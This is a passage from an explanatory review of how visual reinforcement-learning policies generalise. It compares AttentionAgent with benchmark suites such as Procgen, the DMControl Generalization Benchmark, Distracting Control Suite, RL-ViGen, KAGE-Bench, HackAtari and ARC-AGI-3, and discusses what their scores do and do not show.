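The part of AttentionAgent's failure that other policies would share comes from training. The game had only one appearance, so a rule that finds roads and a rule that finds any strong contrast would earn the same reward. A convolutional policy trained on the same tracks could also learn either rule, and its mistakes would also take the car onto the verge.

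In Tang and Ha's experiment with replaced backgrounds, NetRand alone, which has no attention module, barely drove on KOF and DS. So a policy without hard attention can also fail on these images. But NetRand alone covered much of the track on Mt. Fuji and Ukiyoe, where plain AttentionAgent failed. Because the two agents trained on different pictures, the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from attention.

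Hard selection makes the failure more abrupt. If we treat the twenty coordinates as AttentionAgent's representation, the distance ρ is zero as long as the same patches are selected in the same order. Replacing one patch with another a quarter of the picture's width away gives a distance of 0.25, and replacing all ten this way gives about 0.79. A tiny change in the votes can cause such a jump, so the selection step is not Lipschitz. This fits an agent that copes with new colours but collapses when noise replaces the grass.

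Policies without attention can also fail abruptly, however. In the colour test, PPO's scores had a mean of 505 and a standard deviation of 464, close to the largest possible for scores between about −100 and 930. PPO must have driven well in some episodes and hardly at all in others.

AttentionAgent's use of bare coordinates is more distinctive. In a typical convolutional policy, the layers that choose the action receive features from the whole picture, so some evidence of the road can still reach them alongside misleading evidence from the background. When background patches fill all ten of AttentionAgent's slots, its controller receives only their coordinates. But this design does not make failure inevitable, since the same patch selection and the same kind of coordinates worked on Mt. Fuji after training with NetRand's filters.

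## What do visual generalisation benchmarks change, and what do they hold fixed?

The tests of AttentionAgent cover two games and a few replaced backgrounds, too few to show how visual policies in general respond to visual changes. Benchmark suites apply the same set of changes to many agents, but a high score means different things on different suites. Some change a level's layout along with its look, some let the agent train with the distractions it will face in the test, and some change the robot's body as well as the scene.

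### New levels from the same generator

In 2018 most researchers trained and tested an agent on the same game, which is a poor test of generalisation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game built so that agents could be trained and tested on different levels. A program generates each level from a seed. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and the agent earns a reward only for reaching the coin. A new seed changes the arrangement of platforms and obstacles, while the controls, rules and goal stay the same.

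They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They then tested every agent on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels completed by two convolutional networks, the larger of which is known as IMPALA:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
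|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents that solved almost all of their 100 training levels failed on a third of new ones. The larger network didn't help with so few levels, but with 4,000, the gap between its success rates on training and new levels was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for the smaller network. The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and it took 64,000 training mazes to reduce the gap to about one point.

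*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) extended the idea to the 16 games of Procgen. The generator controls the layout, the artwork, the backgrounds, and where and when enemies appear. The main protocol trains an agent on 500 levels for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The 200-level protocol, which *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as common practice, began as an option for researchers with less computing power.

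Another Procgen experiment imitated the way researchers usually train agents on Atari games. The agent played the levels in a fixed order and had to complete each one to reach the next. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order, its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

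A good test score on Procgen is therefore evidence that a policy has learned something common to the generator's levels rather than memorised a few of them. It is much weaker evidence that the policy would still work if the backgrounds were replaced, because the generator draws training and test backgrounds from the same pool. A bad score is hard to interpret because a new level can differ in layout, artwork and background all at once. A good score also may not mean that the agent has learned the intended goal. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that heads right would score the same as one that seeks the coin.

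### Video behind the game

Changing only the background separates the effect of appearance from the effect of layout. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) replaced every black pixel in 16 Atari games, most of which have black backgrounds, with footage of driving cars. The games' objects, rules and rewards stayed the same. With the video added, four standard learning algorithms failed completely in some games and did only slightly worse in others.

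This resembles the test that AttentionAgent failed, except that Zhang and colleagues drew the training and test footage from the same 840 videos, so their agents could practise with the distraction. A good score shows that an agent can learn to play despite a busy background, but not how an agent trained on a black background would perform if it first saw video in the test.

They also compared video with random noise. In the four games they present in detail, agents did best with a black background, worse with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, noise hardly affected two of the algorithms, but video drastically lowered their scores. Noise alters the pixels at least as much as video does, so the number of changed pixels can't explain the difference. Video may be harder because it contains shapes that move consistently, as game objects do, but the experiment doesn't test this.

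When Zhang and colleagues replaced the floor with video in tasks where simulated robots learn to run, hop or swim, the robots' scores hardly changed. The researchers suspected that the policies were ignoring the image, so they replaced all of it with random noise, and two algorithms still learned policies as good as before. A robot can evidently score highly in these tasks with a sequence of movements that doesn't depend on what it sees. Zhang and colleagues left the robot tasks out of their benchmark and recommended pure noise as a check for such policies. Without this check, an agent that ignores the image can appear to generalise perfectly, because its generalisation gap is zero for any visual shift.

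### One scene for training, four kinds for testing

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which Lyu and colleagues used to compare training methods, is closer to AttentionAgent's test. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) bases it on the DeepMind Control Suite, whose tasks include walking, swinging up a pole and catching a ball in a cup. An agent trains for 500,000 steps in one scene with fixed colours. It is then tested, without further training, on four sets of altered scenes with the same physics and rewards.

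Two of the test sets randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the body, one of them more strongly than the other. The other two use video. The easier one replaces only the sky, and the harder one replaces the whole background, including the floor. The table gives average returns for the walking task, where the maximum is 1,000:

| Test set | RAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|
| Mild colour changes | 636 | 811 |
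| Strong colour changes | 400 | 692 |
| Video in place of the sky | 606 | 768 |
| Video in place of the whole background | 56 | 381 |

RAD is a standard agent that trains on randomly cropped images. SODA, Hansen and Wang's own method, trains its policy on ordinary images. It also trains its image-processing layers to produce the same output when a photograph is blended into the scene at half strength.

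Video in the sky harmed RAD less than strong colour changes did, but video behind and beneath the walker cut RAD's return to a tenth of its level with sky video. Hansen and Wang found that ordinary agents tended to rely on shortcuts such as shadows, which may be missing in the test. Anyone claiming that a method copes with video backgrounds therefore needs to specify which of the two sets they used. Hansen and Wang report the sky version in their main results and the harder version in an appendix.

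Because the agent trains in a single scene, a good score on this benchmark shows that its policy can handle surroundings that were absent from the task during training. But the training images may have included similar surroundings from other sources. SODA uses photographs from a collection of 1.8 million, so natural backgrounds are not entirely new to it. This familiarity can't fully explain its results, since the photographs also helped it handle randomly coloured scenes, which look nothing like them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares eleven methods on this benchmark and concludes that good scores require strong alterations of the training images.

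### How much change does it take?

The benchmark's four test sets show that a policy fails between one level of difficulty and the next, but not exactly where. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) uses continuous scales instead. It takes six tasks from the same control suite and varies the object colours, background and camera position, each on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.2 on the camera scale, for example, the camera can swing by up to 18° and be between 0.9 and 1.3 times its normal distance away. The physics stays the same throughout.

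They first trained agents without distractions and then tested them with one kind at a time. The best agents lost half their score at these points:

| Change | Point at which the score halves |
|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6 |
| Camera | 0.2 |
| Background | below 0.1 |

The background scale in this experiment measures how strongly an unfamiliar video is blended into the original. The score halved even though the blended picture was still more than nine-tenths original. The policies were convolutional and had no attention module. Scores were apparently no different when the video played than when it stood still, which suggests that movement was not the main problem.

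The official benchmark combines all three distractions and applies them during training as well as testing, so it measures learning under distraction, as the Atari videos do. One of the better agents, which uses the learning algorithm QT-Opt with random cropping, averaged 820 without distractions. With still distractions, it averaged 317 on the easy setting and 165 on the medium one. With moving distractions on the medium setting, it averaged 103, barely above agents whose camera pointed away from the scene. Interpreting a score on this suite requires knowing whether the agent trained with the distractions.

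Combining the distractions lowers scores more than their separate effects would suggest. On the easy setting with moving distractions, the same agent kept 80% of its score when only the camera changed, 97% when only the colours changed and 87% when only the background changed. If these effects were independent, it would keep about 68% with all three together (0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87), but it kept 42%. Stone and colleagues found the same pattern for every agent and setting they compared in this way. Tests that change one thing at a time can therefore make a policy look more robust than it would be when several things change at once.

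Distractions also changed the ranking of methods. Without them, the SAC agent did about as well as the QT-Opt agent, scoring 836 points to 820. On the easy setting with still distractions, the SAC agent scored 182 and the QT-Opt agent 317.

### When the test changes more than the picture

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, argued that researchers were tuning their methods to a few narrow benchmarks. Their suite combines five families of tasks (walking robots, robot arms at a table, a many-jointed robot hand, driving, and finding a place inside a building) with five kinds of change (appearance, lighting, camera view, the structure of the scene, and the agent's body). It offers 21 of the 25 combinations, because not every change makes sense for every task. Each agent trains in one fixed scene and is tested in the altered ones without further training.

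Yuan and colleagues compared eight algorithms, and none was best throughout. One with an encoder pretrained on photographs did best at indoor navigation when appearance and lighting changed. Another, which trains on images with some spatial frequencies removed, did best at driving in altered weather and light. A third, SGQN, uses saliency maps to keep the parts of the picture that matter to its decisions and remove the rest, an aim close to that of an attention module. It performed best under large camera movements, but did poorly at driving and indoor navigation. Yuan and colleagues attribute those poor results to the first-person view, which has no body in the middle of the picture for the method to single out.

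In a driving test, DrQ, which has no special protection against visual changes, seemed to generalise to some extent. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to take much the same actions whatever the camera showed, like the robots that ran without using visual input.

In RL-ViGen, every algorithm did badly when agents trained on highways were tested on narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts. These tests also took place in heavy rain at sunset, so the shape of the road may not account for the whole drop in performance. Every algorithm also struggled when a policy trained on one model of robot arm had to control another. Yuan and colleagues point out that changing the road or the robot goes beyond the image and alters the available actions or their effects. A policy with perfect perception could still fail, because the movements it learned no longer have the same results. RL-ViGen's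 tests of appearance and lighting therefore support conclusions about vision, but its tests of new roads and robot arms measure more than vision.

| Suite | What changes in the test | What stays fixed | What the agent trains on | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun and Procgen | Layout, obstacles and artwork together | Rules and goal | Hundreds or thousands of levels from the same generator | The policy has not just memorised its levels |
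| Atari with video | Which clip plays | Game objects, rules, rewards | The same 840 videos | The agent can learn despite a busy background |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | Colours or background | Physics, rewards | One clean scene | The policy tolerates unfamiliar surroundings |
| Distracting Control Suite, official setting | Colours, background and camera together | Physics, rewards | Scenes with the same kinds of distraction | The agent can learn despite distractions |
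| RL-ViGen | Appearance, lighting, camera, scene structure or body | Depends on the test | One fixed scene | Depends on the test |
| KAGE-Bench | Usually one visual setting | Physics, rewards, geometry | One specified look, or a few | The policy tolerates that particular change |

### KAGE-Bench: 34 controlled comparisons

KAGE-Bench, which Cherepanov and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is designed to trace a failure to one visual setting across many different kinds of change. None of the older suites was designed to do this. Their theorem about induced state policies implies that any loss of performance must come from the policy's response to the new images.

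The agent runs and jumps through a two-dimensional level that scrolls from left to right. It sees one frame of 128 × 128 pixels at a time, with no memory of earlier frames. It receives rewards for covering new ground and penalties for jumping, standing still and using up time. An episode lasts 500 steps and counts as a success if the agent travels at least 490 units, which is almost the farthest it can go.

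The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of settings, one for training and one for testing. Within a pair, usually only one visual property differs, although one pair changes both the shape and the colour of the agent's character. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained a convolutional PPO agent ten times from different random seeds, for 25 million steps each. They tested it at intervals and kept the best result from each run. The table gives the average success rates, with the loss as a percentage of the training success rate:

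| What changes | Pairs | Success in training | Success in test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
| Look of the agent's character | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% |

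The benchmark calls the third category "layout", but its only pair turns cyan platforms red and leaves their shape alone.

The filters change brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. Removing all colour, which would hardly bother a person, cut the agent's success rate from 100% to 2%. The agent still travelled 87% as far as before, so it could still run and jump, but it almost never reached the end. Some other filters use extreme settings, such as maximum brightness. The published comparisons include no agent trained with the filters, so they don't show how well any policy could play with them.

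Results also differ widely within a category, which the averages don't show. Adding ordinary characters to the level as distractions reduced the agent's success rate by 0 to 1.4%, while adding seven moving shapes that looked exactly like the agent's own character reduced it by 92%. The second test may be partly unfair in Irpan and Song's sense, because an agent that sees a single frame can't always tell which of eight identical shapes it controls.

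### The same test backgrounds, two different results

The background category contains the widest range of losses:

| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success in test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 | 92.2% |
| Black | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Black | 128 images | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93.3% |
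| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18.8% |
| One image | Another image | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6% |
| Three images | Another image | 0.77 | 0.78 | −1.3% |

The remaining three pairs repeat some of these tests with a skeleton as the agent's character, and the results are similar. The loss is 99.0% from black to purple, 8.3% from one photograph to another, and −1.0% from three photographs to another. The small negative losses mean the agent did no worse on the new photograph than on the old ones.

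Exchanging one plain colour for another reduced the agent's success nearly ten times as much as exchanging one detailed photograph for another, although the colour change looks smaller to a person. Two of the rows make the reason clearer, because they use the same test backgrounds (purple, lime and indigo), which were new to both agents. The agent trained on black lost almost all of its success, while the agent trained on red, green and blue lost less than a fifth, and this difference must come from training.

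Splitting the ten pairs by training background shows the same pattern. In the five pairs with a black training background, the average success rate falls from 0.91 to 0.03, a loss of about 96%. In the other five it falls from 0.89 to 0.83, a loss of about 7%. The published average of 53.3% for backgrounds therefore describes neither group. Both that average and the rank of backgrounds among the categories depend on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark includes. For policies trained on a black background, new backgrounds were more harmful than filters.

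So what an agent saw in training can matter more than how large a change looks. A plausible explanation is that an agent trained on a black background can earn full reward by treating everything that isn't black as an object. On a purple background, it would then treat the whole screen as an object. That rule already fails in training if the background is a photograph, so the agent has to find a better way to recognise platforms. Even a single photograph may provide a lot of variety, because by default it scrolls slowly behind the level and each platform appears in front of many parts of it. Cherepanov and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they note that more visual variety in training reduced the losses.

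AttentionAgent's training track was similarly plain, but the two cases are only partly comparable because AttentionAgent coped with moderately recoloured grass, while the PPO agent failed on a plain new colour.

The reassuring results for agents trained on photographs come from tests on only one new photograph. None of the pairs tests these agents on noise or a plain colour, so how far their robustness extends is unknown. Training success rates also depend on a few unlucky runs. The first row's mean of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.10 over ten runs, is what you would get if nine runs always succeeded and one never learned.

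Cherepanov and colleagues also took agents trained on black and tested them on growing mixtures of colours: black alone, then black and white, then black, white and red, and so on up to five colours. The success rate fell with each addition, but this need not mean that each new colour was harder than the last. Each episode has a single colour, and every colour in the mixture is equally common, so an agent that always succeeded on black and always failed on the others would score 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%.

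To test how well an agent could do without using the image, Cherepanov and colleagues ran a policy that jumps to the right at every step. It reached the end in 59% of episodes, although the penalties for jumping gave it a very low return. With noise as the background, the trained agent reached the end in 1% of episodes, far less often than if it had ignored the image and always jumped right.

### Which augmentations helped?

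Cherepanov and colleagues tried several established methods for making policies more robust on eight of the hardest pairs. The only one that worked was covering random rectangles of each training image with random colours. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues had used almost the same technique on CoinRun in 2018, where it improved scores on unseen levels.

With the rectangles, the PPO agent succeeded in every training episode and did better than before on seven of the eight pairs:

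| Change in the test | Success without rectangles | Success with rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of the agent's character | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Four coloured lights | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Maximum brightness | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Strong light in the centre | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| All hues shifted by 180° | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Red platforms in place of cyan ones | 0.32 | 0.04 |

In one of the other two pairs, the background changes from black to noise, and the rectangles raised the average return from −1,979 to −304. In the other, which uses the skeleton, the background changes from black to purple, and they raised it from −1,489 to −261. The agents' returns on their training backgrounds were between −112 and −12. So the rectangles prevented much of the drop in return, but the agents still did much worse than in training.

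The exception is the change of platform colour, where the rectangles made the agent perform far worse. Cherepanov and colleagues don't explain this result. Perhaps the agent learned to ignore blocks of unfamiliar colour, and so ignored the red platform instead of treating it as ground. Lee and colleagues had also seen a risk that their random filters would teach an agent to ignore colour when it matters to the task.

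Four other methods failed to learn the game, with success rates of about 1% even in training. They were PPO with randomly cropped and resized images, and CURL, DrQ and SVEA, which are well known from the DeepMind Control Suite. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that cropping and shifting the image destroys information the agent needs. To time a jump, the agent has to know exactly where its character and the next gap are on the screen, and cropping sometimes removes the character altogether.

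The two versions of PPO support this explanation well, since they share a learning algorithm and differ in how they alter the images. The evidence from CURL, DrQ and SVEA is weaker because these methods also differ from PPO in learning from stored past experience, which means the alterations may not be the only reason they failed. Random cropping was essential for good scores in Stone and colleagues' experiments but led to very poor scores here, so whether an alteration is harmless depends on which features of the image the task requires.

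### The limits of one platform game

KAGE-Bench is precise because it is narrow. It uses a single two-dimensional game with artificial-looking changes, and Cherepanov and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool that can't substitute for the real world. They leave changes of geometry and perspective to future versions.

The choice of pairs also affects the results. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a PPO agent in many settings, then picked 34 pairs on which its losses ranged from small to large. They included some easy pairs to distinguish agents that can't generalise from agents that can't play. The losses therefore show that particular changes can break this kind of policy, but not how often a randomly chosen change would. Another type of agent might find different categories hard, and Cherepanov and colleagues warn against treating the order of difficulty as universal.

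The performance losses from individual changes cannot be combined to predict the loss when several things change at once. In the Distracting Control Suite, changes that were mild on their own did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. A policy could pass most of KAGE-Bench's tests one at a time and still fail in a scene where the background, lighting and colours are all new.

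## How far are these tests from a wholesale change of environment?

Most of the tests described so far change how a game looks but not its rules. Some instead change how the game behaves while keeping its appearance. In the version of Pong where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, any single frame could come from the ordinary game, yet most agents that win ordinary Pong lose this one. Either kind of test could count as drastic, because "drastic" can mean that most of the pixels change or that the control problem changes through new geometry, rules or tasks.

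The table places several tests on both scales. The Atari rows come from HackAtari, the suite of altered games that includes the Pong variation.

| Test | Change in the picture | Change in the control problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, new colours | Most pixels, slightly | None | AttentionAgent: 914 to 866 |
| CarRacing, noise in place of grass | Most pixels, completely | None | AttentionAgent: 914 to −58 |
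| KAGE-Bench, black to purple background | Most pixels | None | PPO's success rate: 90% to 7% |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by 3 pixels | A few pixels | Cover is in a slightly different place | DQN: 4,173 to 475 |
| Pong, opponent that stands still | Almost none in a single frame | Opponent's behaviour | PPO: 18 to −15 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | The walls | Geometry | PPO: 7,225 to 357 |
| RL-ViGen, different robot arm | The arm | How commands move the arm | Seven methods lose 75% to 84% |

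The placements are rough because neither scale has an agreed unit, and results in different rows are not comparable. But performance can drop sharply when few pixels change, and also when the control problem stays the same, so neither scale predicts failure by itself.

### "Hard" means something different in every test

Benchmarks often label their tests "easy" or "hard". Wibowo and colleagues warn that these labels describe settings within one environment and do not put different changes on a common scale. They sorted published results from RL-ViGen and another benchmark, Robust Gymnasium, by the component that changed, and expressed each score as a loss relative to the same method's score without the change. For RL-ViGen they read the training scores off published graphs, so the percentages are approximate. These are the losses of three methods on tasks with a robot hand, all in tests labelled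 "hard":

| Method | Success rate in training | Loss, new colours | Loss, video background | Loss, new camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89% | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 30% | 35% | 81% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 100% | 99% | 76% |

PIE-G, which uses an encoder pretrained on photographs, performed best with new colours and worst with the new camera view. SGQN, the method that uses saliency maps, did worse with new colours than with the new camera view.

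Policies also differ in whether a new background or a new body harms them more. In robot-arm tasks, SGQN lost 38% of its return when only the background changed and 75% when a different arm replaced the one it had trained with. DrQ-v2 lost 90% with the new background and 84% with the new arm.

Measuring generalisation by percentage loss can make a weak policy look better than it is. When policies trained on highways were tested on other kinds of road, DrQ lost 58% of its return and every other method lost more than 80%. But DrQ's return in training was only 38, while most of the others had reached about 90. On the new roads, DrQ scored 16 and the next best method scored 13.

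Robust Gymnasium quantifies its disturbances, but this doesn't make them comparable either. In one experiment, a PPO agent controls a simulated running robot. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the agent's return by 84% when added to its observations and by 34% when added to its actions. Wibowo and colleagues point out that equal standard deviations need not mean equally strong changes.

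They also ran an experiment in a grid of 30 × 30 cells, where agents kept learning after one component changed. Shifting the agent's view by one cell along both axes lowered DQN's average success rate from 96% to 44% over the next 150 episodes, while making the obstacles move lowered it only to 80%. PPO's success rate instead rose from 73% to 76% with the shifted view and fell to 46% with the moving obstacles. These averages are uncertain because there were only five runs per condition, but the contrast between the two algorithms is large.

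The number of studies that test each kind of change depends on how the changes are defined. Wibowo and colleagues classify 11 studies by the component that changes and find none that changes the observation rule. This is partly because they define "state" broadly, so they count new background colours in CarRacing as a change to the starting states rather than to the renderer.

### When the test itself is harder

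New geometry or new rules, unlike a visual shift, can make the game itself harder for every player. Let V be the highest return that any policy could reach with the information it receives. The generalisation gap then has two parts:

gap(π) = (V_train − V_test) + [(V_test − J_test(π)) − (V_train − J_train(π))]

The gap between a policy's training and test returns has two parts. One is the change in difficulty, measured by how much the best possible return drops from training to test. The other is how much further the policy falls short of the best possible return in the test than in training. Suppose a policy scores 90 out of a possible 100 in training and 40 out of a possible 60 in the test. Its gap is 50 points, of which 40 come from the harder test and 10 from the policy.

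Early tests on altered Atari games did not separate these two parts. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested DQN on the alternative modes and difficulty levels that many Atari 2600 games offer. The games' designers had already chosen these changes, which kept the experimenters' preferences out of the test. But Blüml and colleagues object that the altered games were more complex than the originals, so a lower score does not prove that an agent had learned the wrong thing. They built HackAtari mostly from simplifications, for which the first part of the gap should be zero or negative, so any loss comes from the policy.

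### HackAtari: familiar games made easier

The source code of the Atari games is proprietary, so HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, for example, the program reads the ball's horizontal speed from one memory cell. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stays still. Other edits recolour objects, remove enemies or load a different maze. The suite contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

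Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of pixel-based agent on 17 games and 32 listed variations, although their text also gives the number of variations as 30. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of play at normal speed, and received no further training.

To check that the variations were not simply harder, the researchers ran an online study with 15 of the games and one variation of each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The researchers excluded people who had stopped playing actively or had technical problems, which left 128 of the 160 who completed the study. One passage of the paper says 134 remained, without explaining the difference.

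The table gives scores on the original game, then on the variation. IMPALA is a learning algorithm that collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 to 8 | 33 to 35 | 18 to 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 to 0 | 6,244 to 0 | 460 to 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 301 to 9 | 281 to 0 | 1,373 to 7,540 |
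| River Raid: player can rarely shoot | 16,186 to 933 | 17,421 to 1,656 | 2,407 to 13,223 |
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 99 to −1 | 94 to −3 | −3 to −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 to 4 | 303 to 76 | 8 to 10 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 to −15 | 9 to 6 | −15 to −12 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by 3 pixels | 1,406 to 1,158 | 11,514 to 8,252 | 238 to 287 |
| Bank Heist: police cars replace two banks | 1,062 to 0 | 388 to 0 | 269 to 242 |
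| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 7,225 to 357 | 3,652 to 631 | 997 to 674 |

People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, yet it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Blüml and colleagues calculate these losses after subtracting a random player's score. Repeating the calculation with their published scores also gives ten such losses. Nine are clear, but the tenth is Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. It counts as a loss because the random player's score rose more, from 63 to 90.

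Some of the failures have little to do with vision. In Kangaroo, the player can earn points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents prioritise fighting the monkeys over reaching the joey. When the monkeys are removed, the way to the joey is safe, but the agents score nothing.

The smallest edit is in Space Invaders, where Blüml and colleagues moved the shields one or three pixels to the right. They write that people often don't notice. The one-pixel shift lowered DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and the three-pixel shift lowered it to 475. PPO and i-DQN, a newer relative of DQN, did no worse with the one-pixel shift. The edit changes the geometry slightly, because the shields stop shots, but the player can still see exactly where they are.

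In Freeway, the agents' scores depended on the details of the edit. The player guides a chicken across a motorway, and two of the variations stop all the cars but leave them in different places. In the variation that people also played, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA 35. In the other, which apparently parks the cars at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11.

Recolouring had similarly uneven effects. A red boxer reduced all six agents to about the level of random play, but an all-red wall in Breakout did not lower DQN's score (123 with the usual wall, 144 with the red one). In Beylier and colleagues' experiment, DQN lost nearly all its reward when the bricks were recoloured. The choice of colour may explain the difference, since the usual wall already has reddish rows.

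The agents did profit from some simplifications. In Star Gunner, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 when the flying enemies stood still.

The human results are less precise than the averages suggest. With as few as eight people per game, the small gains in Pong and Boxing could be chance. Everyone played the variation last, so practice may have raised the scores, and no group played the original a third time for comparison. Some participants may have known what to expect, because a sample instruction page in the paper includes the line "All cars are stopped." Relative changes also favour beginners, since an agent with 99 of 100 possible points in Boxing can hardly improve, while people who average −3 can. These weaknesses affect the size of the human gains, but they can't explain why agents that score thousands of points in Kangaroo score nothing once the danger is gone.

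### Looking at the right things is not enough

HackAtari also tests what an ideal attention module could achieve. AttentionAgent had to learn which parts of the picture matter, whereas the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) selects them with an object detector. The detector finds the moving objects and masks everything else before the picture reaches a convolutional network. As long as it finds the right objects, a new background cannot replace them in the network's input.

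In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, object masks protected an agent from a change in colours but not from a restriction on shooting. When the colours changed, the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 16,186 to 368, well below the random player's 1,476, while the masked agent's score barely changed, going from 7,948 to 7,638. When the game instead restricted shooting, the masked agent's score fell to 523, about the same as the 520 a random player scores in that version.

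The other object-centric agents also lost little when colours changed but a lot under most changes to the gameplay. Agents with readable decision trees, like the one that exposed the Pong shortcut, did best, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. In Kangaroo without enemies, every object-centric agent scored zero. Some of the mask-based agents had trained on only 40 million frames, a fifth as many as the others, which may have limited their skill.

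Perfect object selection might therefore have prevented AttentionAgent's failure on the noisy background, but it would not have prepared the agent for new rules, because its controller would still choose actions that earned reward under the old ones.

### Games that nobody has trained on

The most extreme change in rules is a completely new game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of such games built by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the first serves as a tutorial. The designers avoided text, numbers and recognisable objects, and required every game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set.

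The score depends on which levels an agent completes and how many actions it takes. According to *VISTA* (2026), the organisers tested 486 members of the public, and each level's baseline is the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns about a quarter of the credit for that level.

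In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives newer scores for other models, from results released in December:

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
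|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

The two columns differ in what the model retains between requests. In the standard set-up it retains only the notes it saves, while the other set-up also preserves its reasoning. This difference changes the score by 30 points or more. The September figures warrant some caution because Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

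These general pretrained models succeed in a different way from a policy trained on one game. They have learned from far more than one game, and they can try an action, infer a rule from the result and plan with it. AttentionAgent always drove with the same controls towards the same goal, so its training didn't require it to learn how to experiment. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing down the rules of unfamiliar games in a shorthand of its own. The games also wait for each move, which gives Astra time to reason, whereas AttentionAgent chooses its next action with 3,667 parameters while the car keeps moving. Astra's best run in the standard set-up cost about $26,000.

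High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are little evidence that a policy can handle replaced backgrounds. Its designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception, so the grids contain no photographs, noise or moving cameras. Perceiving the grid still accounts for some of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games in short strings of text, as closely as their spatial puzzles allowed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. The ARC Prize organisers also caution that closed, deterministic puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

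A private game is new to a model but may still resemble its training data in style. The foundation suspects that AI models had in effect trained for its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned that numbering.

### When is zero-shot success a fair demand?

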